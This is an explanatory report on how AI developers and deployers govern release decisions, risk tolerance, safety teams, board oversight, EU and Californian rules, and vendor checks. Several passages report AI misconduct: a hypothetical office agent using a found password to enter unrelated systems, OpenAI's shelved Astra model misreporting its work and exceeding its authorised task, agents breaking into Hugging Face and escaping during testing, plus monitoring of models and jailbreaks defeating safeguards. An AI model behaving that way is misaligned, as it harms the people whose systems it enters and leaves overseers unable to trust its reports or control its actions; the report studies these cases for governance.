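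At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer review reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then share their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who approves a release is badly placed to criticise it afterwards. The trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, but that is a slow way to influence an imminent release. Anthropic has since revised its framework, and the Future of Life Institute criticises the new version for retreating from earlier commitments to pause.

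Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, but Schuett describes it as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Meta scored well for explaining how it makes release decisions, but got only partial credit for the leadership team it mentions and none for internal audit. Because Mark Zuckerberg has voting control, a board committee could not overrule him for long. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI may therefore have no set way to get a bad test result to someone who would act on it.

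### A contested release, nine days before launch

Suppose that nine days before a developer plans to release an AI agent for office work, its safety team finishes 200 test runs. In three of them, the agent found a password in a document and used it to enter a system unrelated to its task. The company had agreed in advance to accept a failure rate of at most 1%, and this is 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 real tasks would lead to about 150 intrusions. The head of safety objects to the release. The head of product replies that the test document was unrealistic and that customers are expecting the agent.

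Under a good design, the dispute could go like this:

- **Nine days before launch:** The head of safety files a written objection, which automatically puts the launch on hold. She includes the test results and states what evidence would change her mind.
- **Eight days before:** The head of product answers in writing. A separate team repeats the test with a more realistic document, and the agent misuses the password in four of 200 runs.
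- **Seven days before:** The chief risk officer, who has no responsibility for products, reads both sides and keeps the hold in place. The head of product appeals to the board's safety committee. The head of safety could have appealed to it too if the officer had lifted the hold.
- **Five days before:** The committee receives the objection, the reply and both sets of results in full, with a note from internal audit on whether everyone followed the procedure. It hears from the chief executive, then questions the head of safety without him in the room.
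- **Four days before:** The committee allows a version that cannot log in to other systems to launch on time. The full version has to wait for a fix and a new test.

The company records who made the decision, what evidence they had, their reasons, any disagreement and what new finding would reopen the question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

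The new test also needs enough runs to show whether the fix worked. If the fix did nothing and the true failure rate were still 1.5%, the chance of 200 runs without a failure would be 0.985^200, or about 5%. With 1,000 runs, it would be less than one in a million. The committee therefore asks for 1,000 runs without a failure, and the safety team needs the computing power to do them.

Now suppose the same thing happens under a poor design. The head of safety reports to the head of product, who also decides her bonus. She raises the problem in a meeting, and he asks her to prove that the agent would do this to a real customer. She can't, because no computing time is available for another test. Three days before launch, the chief executive asks whether anyone in the room thinks the release is unacceptable. The head of safety's deputy stays silent. The company raises the acceptable failure rate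 to 2%, which the agent meets, and launches the agent on time.

The minutes read "safety concerns discussed and resolved". The head of safety can appeal only to the chief executive, who has already decided. The board learns of the launch five weeks later, from a slide that shows the safety status as green.

The second company changed its standard to fit the test result, although nobody hid the result or released the agent without discussing it. The next product will start from 2%. The company would also find it hard to explain its decision with only one sentence in the minutes. The EU code expects signatories to keep track of key decisions about systemic risk so they can show them to regulators. Directors might also face questions about personal liability if they had set up a system that kept such warnings from them.

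### Veto or advice

The main argument for giving a safety team only an advisory role is that everyone knows who is responsible if the chief executive makes the final decision. A team with an absolute veto might also block too many releases, because it would be blamed for any harm but get little credit for a successful product. Or it might come under so much pressure that it never used the veto.

When the safety team can only give advice, a launch goes ahead unless someone with more power acts on that advice. With the hold in the example, the team can stop the launch on its own, though not permanently, and the launch waits until someone outside the product teams decides whether to restart it.

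For severe risks, a hold is usually the better choice because an unnecessary one costs some days of revenue and annoys customers, whereas releasing a model that should have been held may be impossible to undo. For instance, if the company publishes the model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can copy them. Advice is enough for minor defects that the company can fix after launch. If every defect triggered a hold, people would soon look for ways around it.

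### Separate safety teams or safety staff inside product teams

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). According to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, the reported change moved the team's duties into existing groups, with different groups covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring research, safety and model development closer together.

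A good argument for this kind of integration is that safety staff who work alongside engineers hear about design choices early, when changes are still easy to make. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and its objections then look like obstruction.

Staff inside a product team share its deadlines and usually its manager. Schuett warns that people who both build and evaluate a model may play down worrying results, sometimes without realising it. Boeing's engineers faced a similar conflict when they approved designs on the regulator's behalf.

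A company can get most of the benefits of both embedded and independent safety staff by having them work with the product team every day while the chief risk officer decides their pay and promotion. A small separate team should still rerun the tests that determine whether a model is released. If a company moved all its safety staff into product teams without either protection, they would be much less effective at challenging those teams, even if their number stayed the same.

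### Pay, promotion and staffing

Measure 8.3 of the EU code lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Suppose a head of product can earn a $300,000 bonus, with half depending on an on-time launch and 4% on safety, the share that product safety had in Boeing's 2022 award. She would lose $150,000 for launching late but at most $12,000 for a poor safety score. Even if the company raised the safety share to 20%, she would still lose more than twice as much for a delay as for the worst possible safety score.

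The better fix is to remove the penalty for a justified delay. The company can treat a launch as on time if the chief risk officer or board committee put it on hold. It should also keep the head of product out of promotion decisions about anyone who objected to her launch. Otherwise, staff who see one colleague's career stall after objecting may decide not to use their written right to object.

There is little evidence on safety staffing. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that spending on their roles is tiny compared with spending on making systems more powerful. She calls her estimate rough. Companies also label jobs differently, so an engineer who builds safeguards might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another.

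Headcount is also a poor measure of whether staff can influence a decision. It would be more useful to know how quickly the safety team can rerun a disputed test, and what happened to the last few people who objected to a launch. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, raised the second issue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's board committee and advisory group. They wrote that the way the company handled their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their side of a disputed case, but such fear could weaken even a large safety team.

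### Can a board really stop a release?

A founder with voting control can delay a profitable product without worrying that shareholders will revolt. This may help if the founder cares about safety, but nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. Independent directors can overrule or replace a chief executive, so in principle they offer more protection.

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, he returned and some of the directors resigned. The board had the legal power to fire him, but that was not enough once much of the company had sided with him. Delaying a launch by two weeks is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, so a narrow power to delay may be more useful than a broad power that directors are afraid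 to use.

Some doubt that boards can manage even this. Non-executive directors work part-time, usually know less about the models than the staff do, and depend on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. A committee of such directors could end up approving whatever management proposes. The White House Accord's promise of a board committee does not solve this problem.

Schuett argues for internal audit because auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and report to the board without going through management. He accepts that auditors can lose their independence from management and that their value depends on how good they are. In other industries, critics complain that auditors step in too late or side with management. The evidence that auditors reduce risk is also limited. In one survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived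 a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions may have been wrong.

A board needs to know whether a model met the conditions the company set in advance and whether anyone responsible for safety still objects. It does not have to assess the model from scratch. Part-time directors can handle both questions if objections reach them directly and in full. They should also have their own budget for outside experts, because otherwise they would have to rely on the executives to explain the technical parts.

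This reply works only if directors are willing to use their power, and outsiders currently have little way to tell whether they are. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Board committees could help by publishing how many releases they reviewed, how many they delayed and how many they allowed despite an objection from the safety team.

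## Assessing and accepting risk when developing a model

A board can check whether a model met the company's conditions only if they were set before the test results came in. Developers set these conditions through a risk process, which ends when a person with authority accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, called residual risk. The table below divides the process into ten steps and matches them to the EU code's commitments and to the topics that California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover.

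| Step | EU code | SB 53 topic | When to do it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the risks | Commitment 2 | Catastrophic risks, as the statute defines them | Before training |
| 2. Model how harm would occur | Commitments 2 and 3 | Assessing catastrophic risk | Before training |
| 3. Set the risk tolerance | Commitments 1 and 4 | None | Before training |
| 4. Choose measurable indicators | Commitments 1 and 4 | Capability thresholds | Before training |
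| 5. Test the model | Commitment 3 | Assessment against the thresholds; use of outside assessors | During training |
| 6. Apply safeguards | Commitments 5 and 6 | Mitigations; security of unreleased model weights | Security before training, the rest before internal use |
| 7. Estimate the residual risk | Commitments 3 and 4 | Adequacy of the mitigations | Before extensive internal use |
| 8. Decide whether to proceed | Commitment 4 | Review before release or extensive internal use; risks from internal use | Before a large training run, then before internal use and release |
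| 9. Document the decision | Commitments 1 and 7 | The published framework itself | From the first decision |
| 10. Repeat | Commitments 1, 3 and 7 | Updating the framework | After any material change |

SB 53's other topics are the use of recognised standards, the response to safety incidents and internal governance.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the full risk assessment process before a developer puts a model on the EU market. During training, it requires only lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the developer has chosen in advance. But a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so it needs a risk tolerance and thresholds before a large training run begins.

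Companies need to decide separately whether to accept the risks of using a model internally, because internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the public product. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. It applies the framework to covered models it releases but only to some internal ones.

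### From a worry to a measurement

Signatories of the EU code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For example, a developer whose model is popular with teenagers might identify harm to their mental health as a risk.

The next step is to write down how the harm would happen. Suppose a developer fears that criminals will use its model to shut down hospital networks. A criminal would have to get access to the model, get around its safeguards, use it to find a weakness in a hospital's network, break in, and keep the systems down long enough to hurt patients. The developer can test on its own whether the model finds the weakness, but it will need hospital security staff to tell it how often a break-in would endanger patients.

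Most developers use a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and its first edition found such thresholds in every framework it studied. The EU code requires the levels to be measurable. At least one must lie above what the model can do now, and the developer must estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest level its models have reached so far.

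A capability threshold is different from a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk a company has decided in advance to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI publish capability thresholds but no figure for their risk tolerance. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such an incident would be too high.

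Reassuring test results are more trustworthy when the question was hard than when it was easy, but even those results become outdated. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may later reveal more. In the past, when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

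The EU code similarly requires a safety margin to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after the test, and safeguards that users get around or switch off.

Safeguards include filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests, and giving access to vetted users first. Commitment 6 also requires developers to protect the model's weights from theft. This protection has to last until the developer deletes or publishes the weights. The code expects developers to plan for several kinds of attackers, including a group with the skills of about ten experienced professionals, several months, and a budget of up to €1 million.

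The developer then explains its decision to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report under Commitment 7. The report must justify accepting the risk and describe how the developer made the decision. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a developer to show only its best examples. A developer must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss undermines the justification.

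### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer expects 200 serious attempts a year to use its model against hospitals, and each has a 0.5% chance of success with the model's help. Without safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.005 = 1 a year. This is an average, so some years would have none and others several. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is about 63%.

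If safeguards stop 95% of the attempts, the expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The company has set its tolerance at 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years, so it would have to stop 99% of the attempts before it released the model.

The calculation multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. The table shows how the result changes if the first two estimates are wrong by a factor of five.

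| Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected attacks a year if safeguards stop 95% | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 75% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 95% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 99.96% |

The second row also suggests that the company could release the model only to vetted customers. If this reduced the attempts to 40, the company's existing safeguards would just meet the tolerance.

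Small errors in estimating how well safeguards work matter more as the share of attempts they must stop approaches 100%. If a company thinks it stops 99% of attempts but stops only 97%, the residual risk is three times what it reported. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attempts get through, it would need to stop about 300 realistic attempts in a row. To show that fewer than 0.2% get through, it would need to stop about 1,500.

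Safeguards that do well in testing may not keep doing so, because attackers share methods. Suppose the safeguards normally stop 99% of attempts, but a published jailbreak (a technique for getting around them) defeats them completely for two weeks a year. About eight of the 200 attempts would fall in those two weeks. The expected number of successful attacks would rise to about 0.048, nearly five times the tolerance. The developer would therefore need to know how fast it can repair its safeguards as well as what share of attempts they usually stop.

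The tolerance is also debatable because it covers only one model from one company. If ten similar models each met it exactly, the public would face 0.1 successful attacks a year.

### False precision or hidden judgement

Critics call figures like these false precision. Nobody can count the attempts to misuse a model before its release, and the worst attacks are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. An honest developer might only be able to say that there will be between 40 and 1,000 attempts, that each has a 0.1% to 2.5% chance of success, and that safeguards stop 90% to 99% of them. The expected number of attacks is then between 0.0004 and 2.5 a year, which ranges from 1/25 of the tolerance to 250 times the tolerance. A report that gave only 0.05 would conceal this range, and a manager who wanted to launch could adjust one estimate until the model passed.

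An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer to allow for further scaling of its models. However, the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and it could not confidently predict one with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

Defenders of the calculation reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the level down. If a report describes the risk only as "low", one director may take this to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 10,000 chance, and they could approve the release without noticing that they disagree. Writing down the numbers also shows which estimate affects the result most, so the company knows what to investigate next.

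Under the EU code, a signatory can describe a risk as "moderate", place it in a grid of probability and severity, or give numerical ranges.

The defenders have the better argument if the company reports the whole range and explains where each estimate comes from. In the example, a range from far below the tolerance to far above it is a reason to hold the release or restrict access. The calculation becomes harmful when the company treats the middle figure as a measurement.

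### Three frameworks compared

The table compares the versions of the three companies' frameworks that were the latest available in mid-2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025), plus a separate framework for legal duties | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (April 2026) |
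| Thresholds | Known chemical or biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" capability; three tiers for each of three risks in the legal framework | Tracked Capability Levels, then Critical Capability Levels |
| Who accepts the risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in one case | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Executives |
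| What stops a release | A judgement that the risks outweigh the benefits; a duty to delay in two narrow cases | Residual risk above an acceptable level | A decision that the risk is unacceptable |
| If competitors do less | It can proceed, with extra approval and disclosure | It can adjust its requirements if overall risk does not rise | The February 2025 version made adoption partly dependent on other developers |

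*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* adds an earlier warning stage, the Tracked Capability Level, which triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level. The company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google DeepMind (2025) says its process includes explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, and someone can at least question those decisions later.

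After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its safeguards to more of its work before release, including training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. In the most serious cases, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

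OpenAI estimates that running this monitoring all the time adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. Until it does, much of the public's protection during training depends on a company announcement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If progress normally multiplied a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, progress at double the speed would multiply it by about 81.

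In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Its reason is that the trend might then continue. But AI could do a large share of the research in that situation without triggering the threshold, as long as it could not replace the whole staff. Anthropic's duties to delay a model apply only above this threshold, as does the automatic requirement for an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report.

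### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if it fell behind on safety. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed that description.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that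 people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a single company cannot control the total risk. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

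The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its current protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, while protection against theft by the most capable states is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic promises to delay a model above its automated research threshold if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. In the first case, the duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant.

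It has also added risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. These cover some internal models as well as public ones, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version, so more people inside the company can notice if the public version is misleading.

Williams and Freund first viewed the new policy negatively but became more positive. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to retain a promise that the company would not honor, and they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. Their main concerns are that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that the company still largely assesses its own work. The blogger Zvi is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling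 Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is right, but that freedom helps staff who want a pause less than a rule would. Under the old wording, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a sentence that required the company to stop. Now the employee has to win an argument about drawbacks, benefits and competitors, probably close to a launch. The old requirement was weaker than it looked, but it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed.

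The change in wording has less legal effect than it appears to, because Anthropic calls this policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Readers need both documents to tell which of Anthropic's promises California can enforce.

### When competitors do less

Clauses about competitors rely on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If a rival in the hospital example releases an equally capable model without safeguards, criminals can switch to it, and the expected number of successful attacks returns to 1 a year. The first developer could then argue that removing its own safeguards would add almost no risk.

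This may be true for that developer, but every other developer can make the same argument. If they all do, none of them has a reason to restore its safeguards, and the expected number stays at 1 when it could have been close to 0.01.

The two American companies limit the argument in different ways. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk does not increase (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI would make that judgement itself. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, to publish its comparison with competitors, and to describe what it did to encourage regulation.

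Anthropic's version is easier to check because it leaves a record and involves people outside management. Neither version prevents all the companies from lowering their safeguards together.

Commitment 4 of the EU code has no general exception of this kind, although developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The code does exempt a model from the security duties in Commitment 6 if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is narrower, and an outsider can check whether such a model exists.

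### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had designed the model to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex with less human help. In its own tests, the company found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The new model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

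NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

Test results therefore stopped a product that was in some ways more useful than its predecessor. This happened a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted the most attention.

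It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI stopped the model because of its published framework. The "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do, whereas Jain's reasons concerned how this one behaved. In its legal framework, OpenAI covers deception and unauthorised action under loss of control, but calls most of those tiers exploratory. The company may have applied a separate, unpublished release standard.

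OpenAI also released too little information for anyone to repeat the judgement. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Without the scores and the pass mark, outsiders could not tell whether a later version passed because the model had improved or because OpenAI had lowered the pass mark.

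At the time, OpenAI was under pressure from both Altman's call for a slowdown and several incidents it had just disclosed. A company under that much scrutiny may stop a model that it would have released a year earlier. We also can't tell from one stopped release how many models with similar problems were released.

A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. The models that escaped during the summer were being tested at the time, so the company still needs to decide who may run the shelved model, with which tools and for what purpose.

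### The unresolved steps

The standards that other industries use do not yet fit these models well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of Oxford and other institutions, finds open problems in risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and assume a system with narrower uses.

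Safety standards call for a developer to state a product's intended use and likely users during planning, then set goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A manufacturer of insulin pumps can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose model can describe only some of its uses. Customers will find others after release, so any list of risks made during planning is incomplete.

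Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into three kinds: those where scientists have not reached consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. The distinction helps because each kind needs a different remedy.

Estimating the chance of success in the hospital example is a scientific problem. No accepted method converts a score on a hacking test into the probability of a real attack. Solving this requires better experiments and data from real misuse, which developers would have to share, rather than longer company reports.

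Arguments about marginal risk are hard to reconcile with established practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe mitigation as reducing a risk until it is acceptable under criteria that the organisation chose at the planning stage. A developer that proceeds because its competitors are just as dangerous is judging its risk against theirs instead of against those criteria. Regulators and standards bodies would have to decide whether to allow this, since each developer has an interest in the outcome.

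Failures of implementation are the easiest to correct because the company already knows what it should have done. If it agreed to run 300 attacks against its safeguards but stopped at 50 because the launch was near, its managers can provide the time and computing power to run the rest, or postpone the launch.

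## Managing risk when deploying an AI system

A bank, hospital or employer that uses another company's AI decides what to use the model for and when to stop using it, but not whether the developer releases it. A&O Shearman's *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) places most businesses in a "squeezed middle" between the vendors they depend on and the customers they serve. A deployer's risk process therefore has to cover its vendors as well as its own staff.

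### Eight steps and their records

| Step | Record to keep | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Every AI system, with its owner, purpose, data and vendor | Staff use tools that nobody has registered |
| 2. Classification by use | The risk tier of each use and the reason for it | Nobody reclassifies a tool when its use changes |
| 3. Impact assessment | Who could suffer harm, how, and what the company would do | Staff copy the vendor's description of the risks |
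| 4. Vendor checks and contract | Test results, the vendor's answers and the signed terms | The company takes a vendor's test as proof for a different use |
| 5. Human oversight | Reviewers' names and training, and how often they overrule the system | Reviewers lack time or authority |
| 6. Logging | Inputs, outputs, model version and the final human decision | Only the vendor has the logs, or it deletes them too soon |
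| 7. Monitoring | Results compared with limits set in advance | The company tracks whether the system is running but not whom it harms |
| 8. Withdrawal | Who can stop the system, what replaces it and the date of the last test | Nobody can do the work without the system |

*AI Platform Risk Assessments* (Mushahwar, 2026) recommends mapping all uses of AI within three months, and lists the inventory among the documents a company should have ready before a regulator asks. A survey of managers will miss some uses, because employees sign up for chatbots on their own, many can now build AI agents, and updates add AI features to ordinary software. The company can find some of these tools through invoices and login records, and staff will report more if it promises not to punish late registration.

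The company should classify each use separately, because one product can have several. Using a chatbot to summarise meetings creates little risk, but someone could ask the same chatbot to rank job applicants. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's four tiers as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk. Having a person sign off on the result does not always lower the tier. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the tier depends on how much the system actually influences the decision, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). A recruiter who formally makes every decision may therefore still be using a high-risk system.

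A company can also be a deployer without running the software itself. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) gives an example from the Commission's transparency guidelines, in which a brand that merely commissions an advertising agency is not a deployer. A brand that directs how the agency uses AI probably is one, so the inventory should include AI that agencies use under the company's direction.

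In its impact assessment, a hospital that uses an AI system to rank patients by need would ask which patients' needs the system might underestimate, how long staff would take to notice, and what would happen to those patients in the meantime. The hospital should also decide which result would make it stop using the system. That decision is easier to make before the hospital has paid for the system and retrained its staff.

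### Vendor tests and contract terms

Suppose a vendor shows that its screening tool picked strong candidates from 50,000 applications for software jobs in the United States. A German hospital can learn little from this about how well the tool will rank nurses. The hospital could run the tool on a few hundred of its own past applications, without acting on the results, and compare the ranking with experienced recruiters' judgement.

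Mushahwar recommends contract terms covering safety, bias, privacy, audit rights, the use of data for training, and notice to customers when the model changes. Customers need this notice because test results for one version may not hold for the next. The contract should also give the company access to its logs and require the vendor to help with investigations. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, also advises companies to check their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations.

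A small company may not be able to negotiate any of this, but it can still choose a vendor that publishes its test results, run its own trial, or avoid using the tool for decisions about people.

Vendors also use their terms to limit their own duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool can become a provider, and the original vendor must then normally supply documentation and technical access. But the vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

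### Oversight that works and systems that stop

A loan officer who reviews 120 files in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If she has to write a justification whenever she rejects the system's recommendation but can accept it with one click, she will usually accept it.

The bank can measure the problem by planting errors. If it puts 20 wrong recommendations into the queue and reviewers correct eight, human review catches about 40% of errors of that kind. The bank should then give reviewers more time, or stop treating their approval as its main safeguard.

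Logs need to show which model version produced each result. Otherwise the bank cannot tell which applicants a faulty update affected. Mushahwar suggests opening the real logs during a practice incident, so that the company learns what they contain before it needs them.

A company also needs a plan for how the work will get done after it withdraws an AI system. If a bank processes 2,000 loan applications a week with the system and its remaining staff can handle 500 by hand, switching the system off creates a backlog of 1,500 in the first week. The bank should decide in advance which applications come first and whom it can call in to help. Otherwise managers will be reluctant to stop the system even when they have good reason to.

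### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Companies often organise this work around one of two voluntary standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It has four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible, how much risk the company accepts and when a problem goes to someone more senior.
- **Map:** find out where the company uses AI, on what data, and whom it could harm.
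- **Measure:** test performance, bias, privacy and security against criteria set in advance.
- **Manage:** monitor the system in use, respond to problems, and restore an earlier version or withdraw the system if necessary.

NIST's framework sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it. This makes the framework easy to adapt, but a company's claim to follow it means little without records of what the company did.

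ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. To meet them, a company must define which activities the system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, choose controls, and justify leaving out any control the standard lists. It must also train staff, run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems found. An outside body can certify that the company meets these requirements, usually for three years with yearly checks.

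A certificate is evidence that the company had the required processes and that auditors found them working in the samples they examined. It does not show that a particular tool is accurate, fair or legal. The certificate may not cover the tool the customer is buying, so the customer should read its scope. Boeing's written procedures also matched recognised frameworks, but they did not prevent its safety failures.

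Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company may avoid liability if it substantially complies with the NIST framework or another recognised standard, according to Baker Botts. The law offers similar protection to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, which removes one reason to avoid looking for problems. These protections apply only to liability under the Texas law, so a company could still face a claim under federal discrimination law.

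GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 is no longer a legal defence in Colorado. In the EU, a system that follows harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal has a presumption of conformity with the requirements for the system. This presumption does not cover the deployer's duty to oversee the system properly, and a company should not assume that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate provides it.

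### A deployer's duties under the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, already applies to every company that deploys AI in its business, whatever the risk. It originally required companies to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff as far as they could. Since July 2026, companies have instead had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the Act now states that they need not guarantee any individual's level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. Some guidance for employers still describes the old duty.

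The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says that enforcement of Article 4, which covers AI literacy, starts on 2 August 2026. A sensible training programme differs by job. Recruiters, for example, need to know when a screening tool is likely to be wrong and how to overrule it, which a general video about AI will not teach them.

Article 26 covers deployers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The deployer must:

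- follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and representative;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
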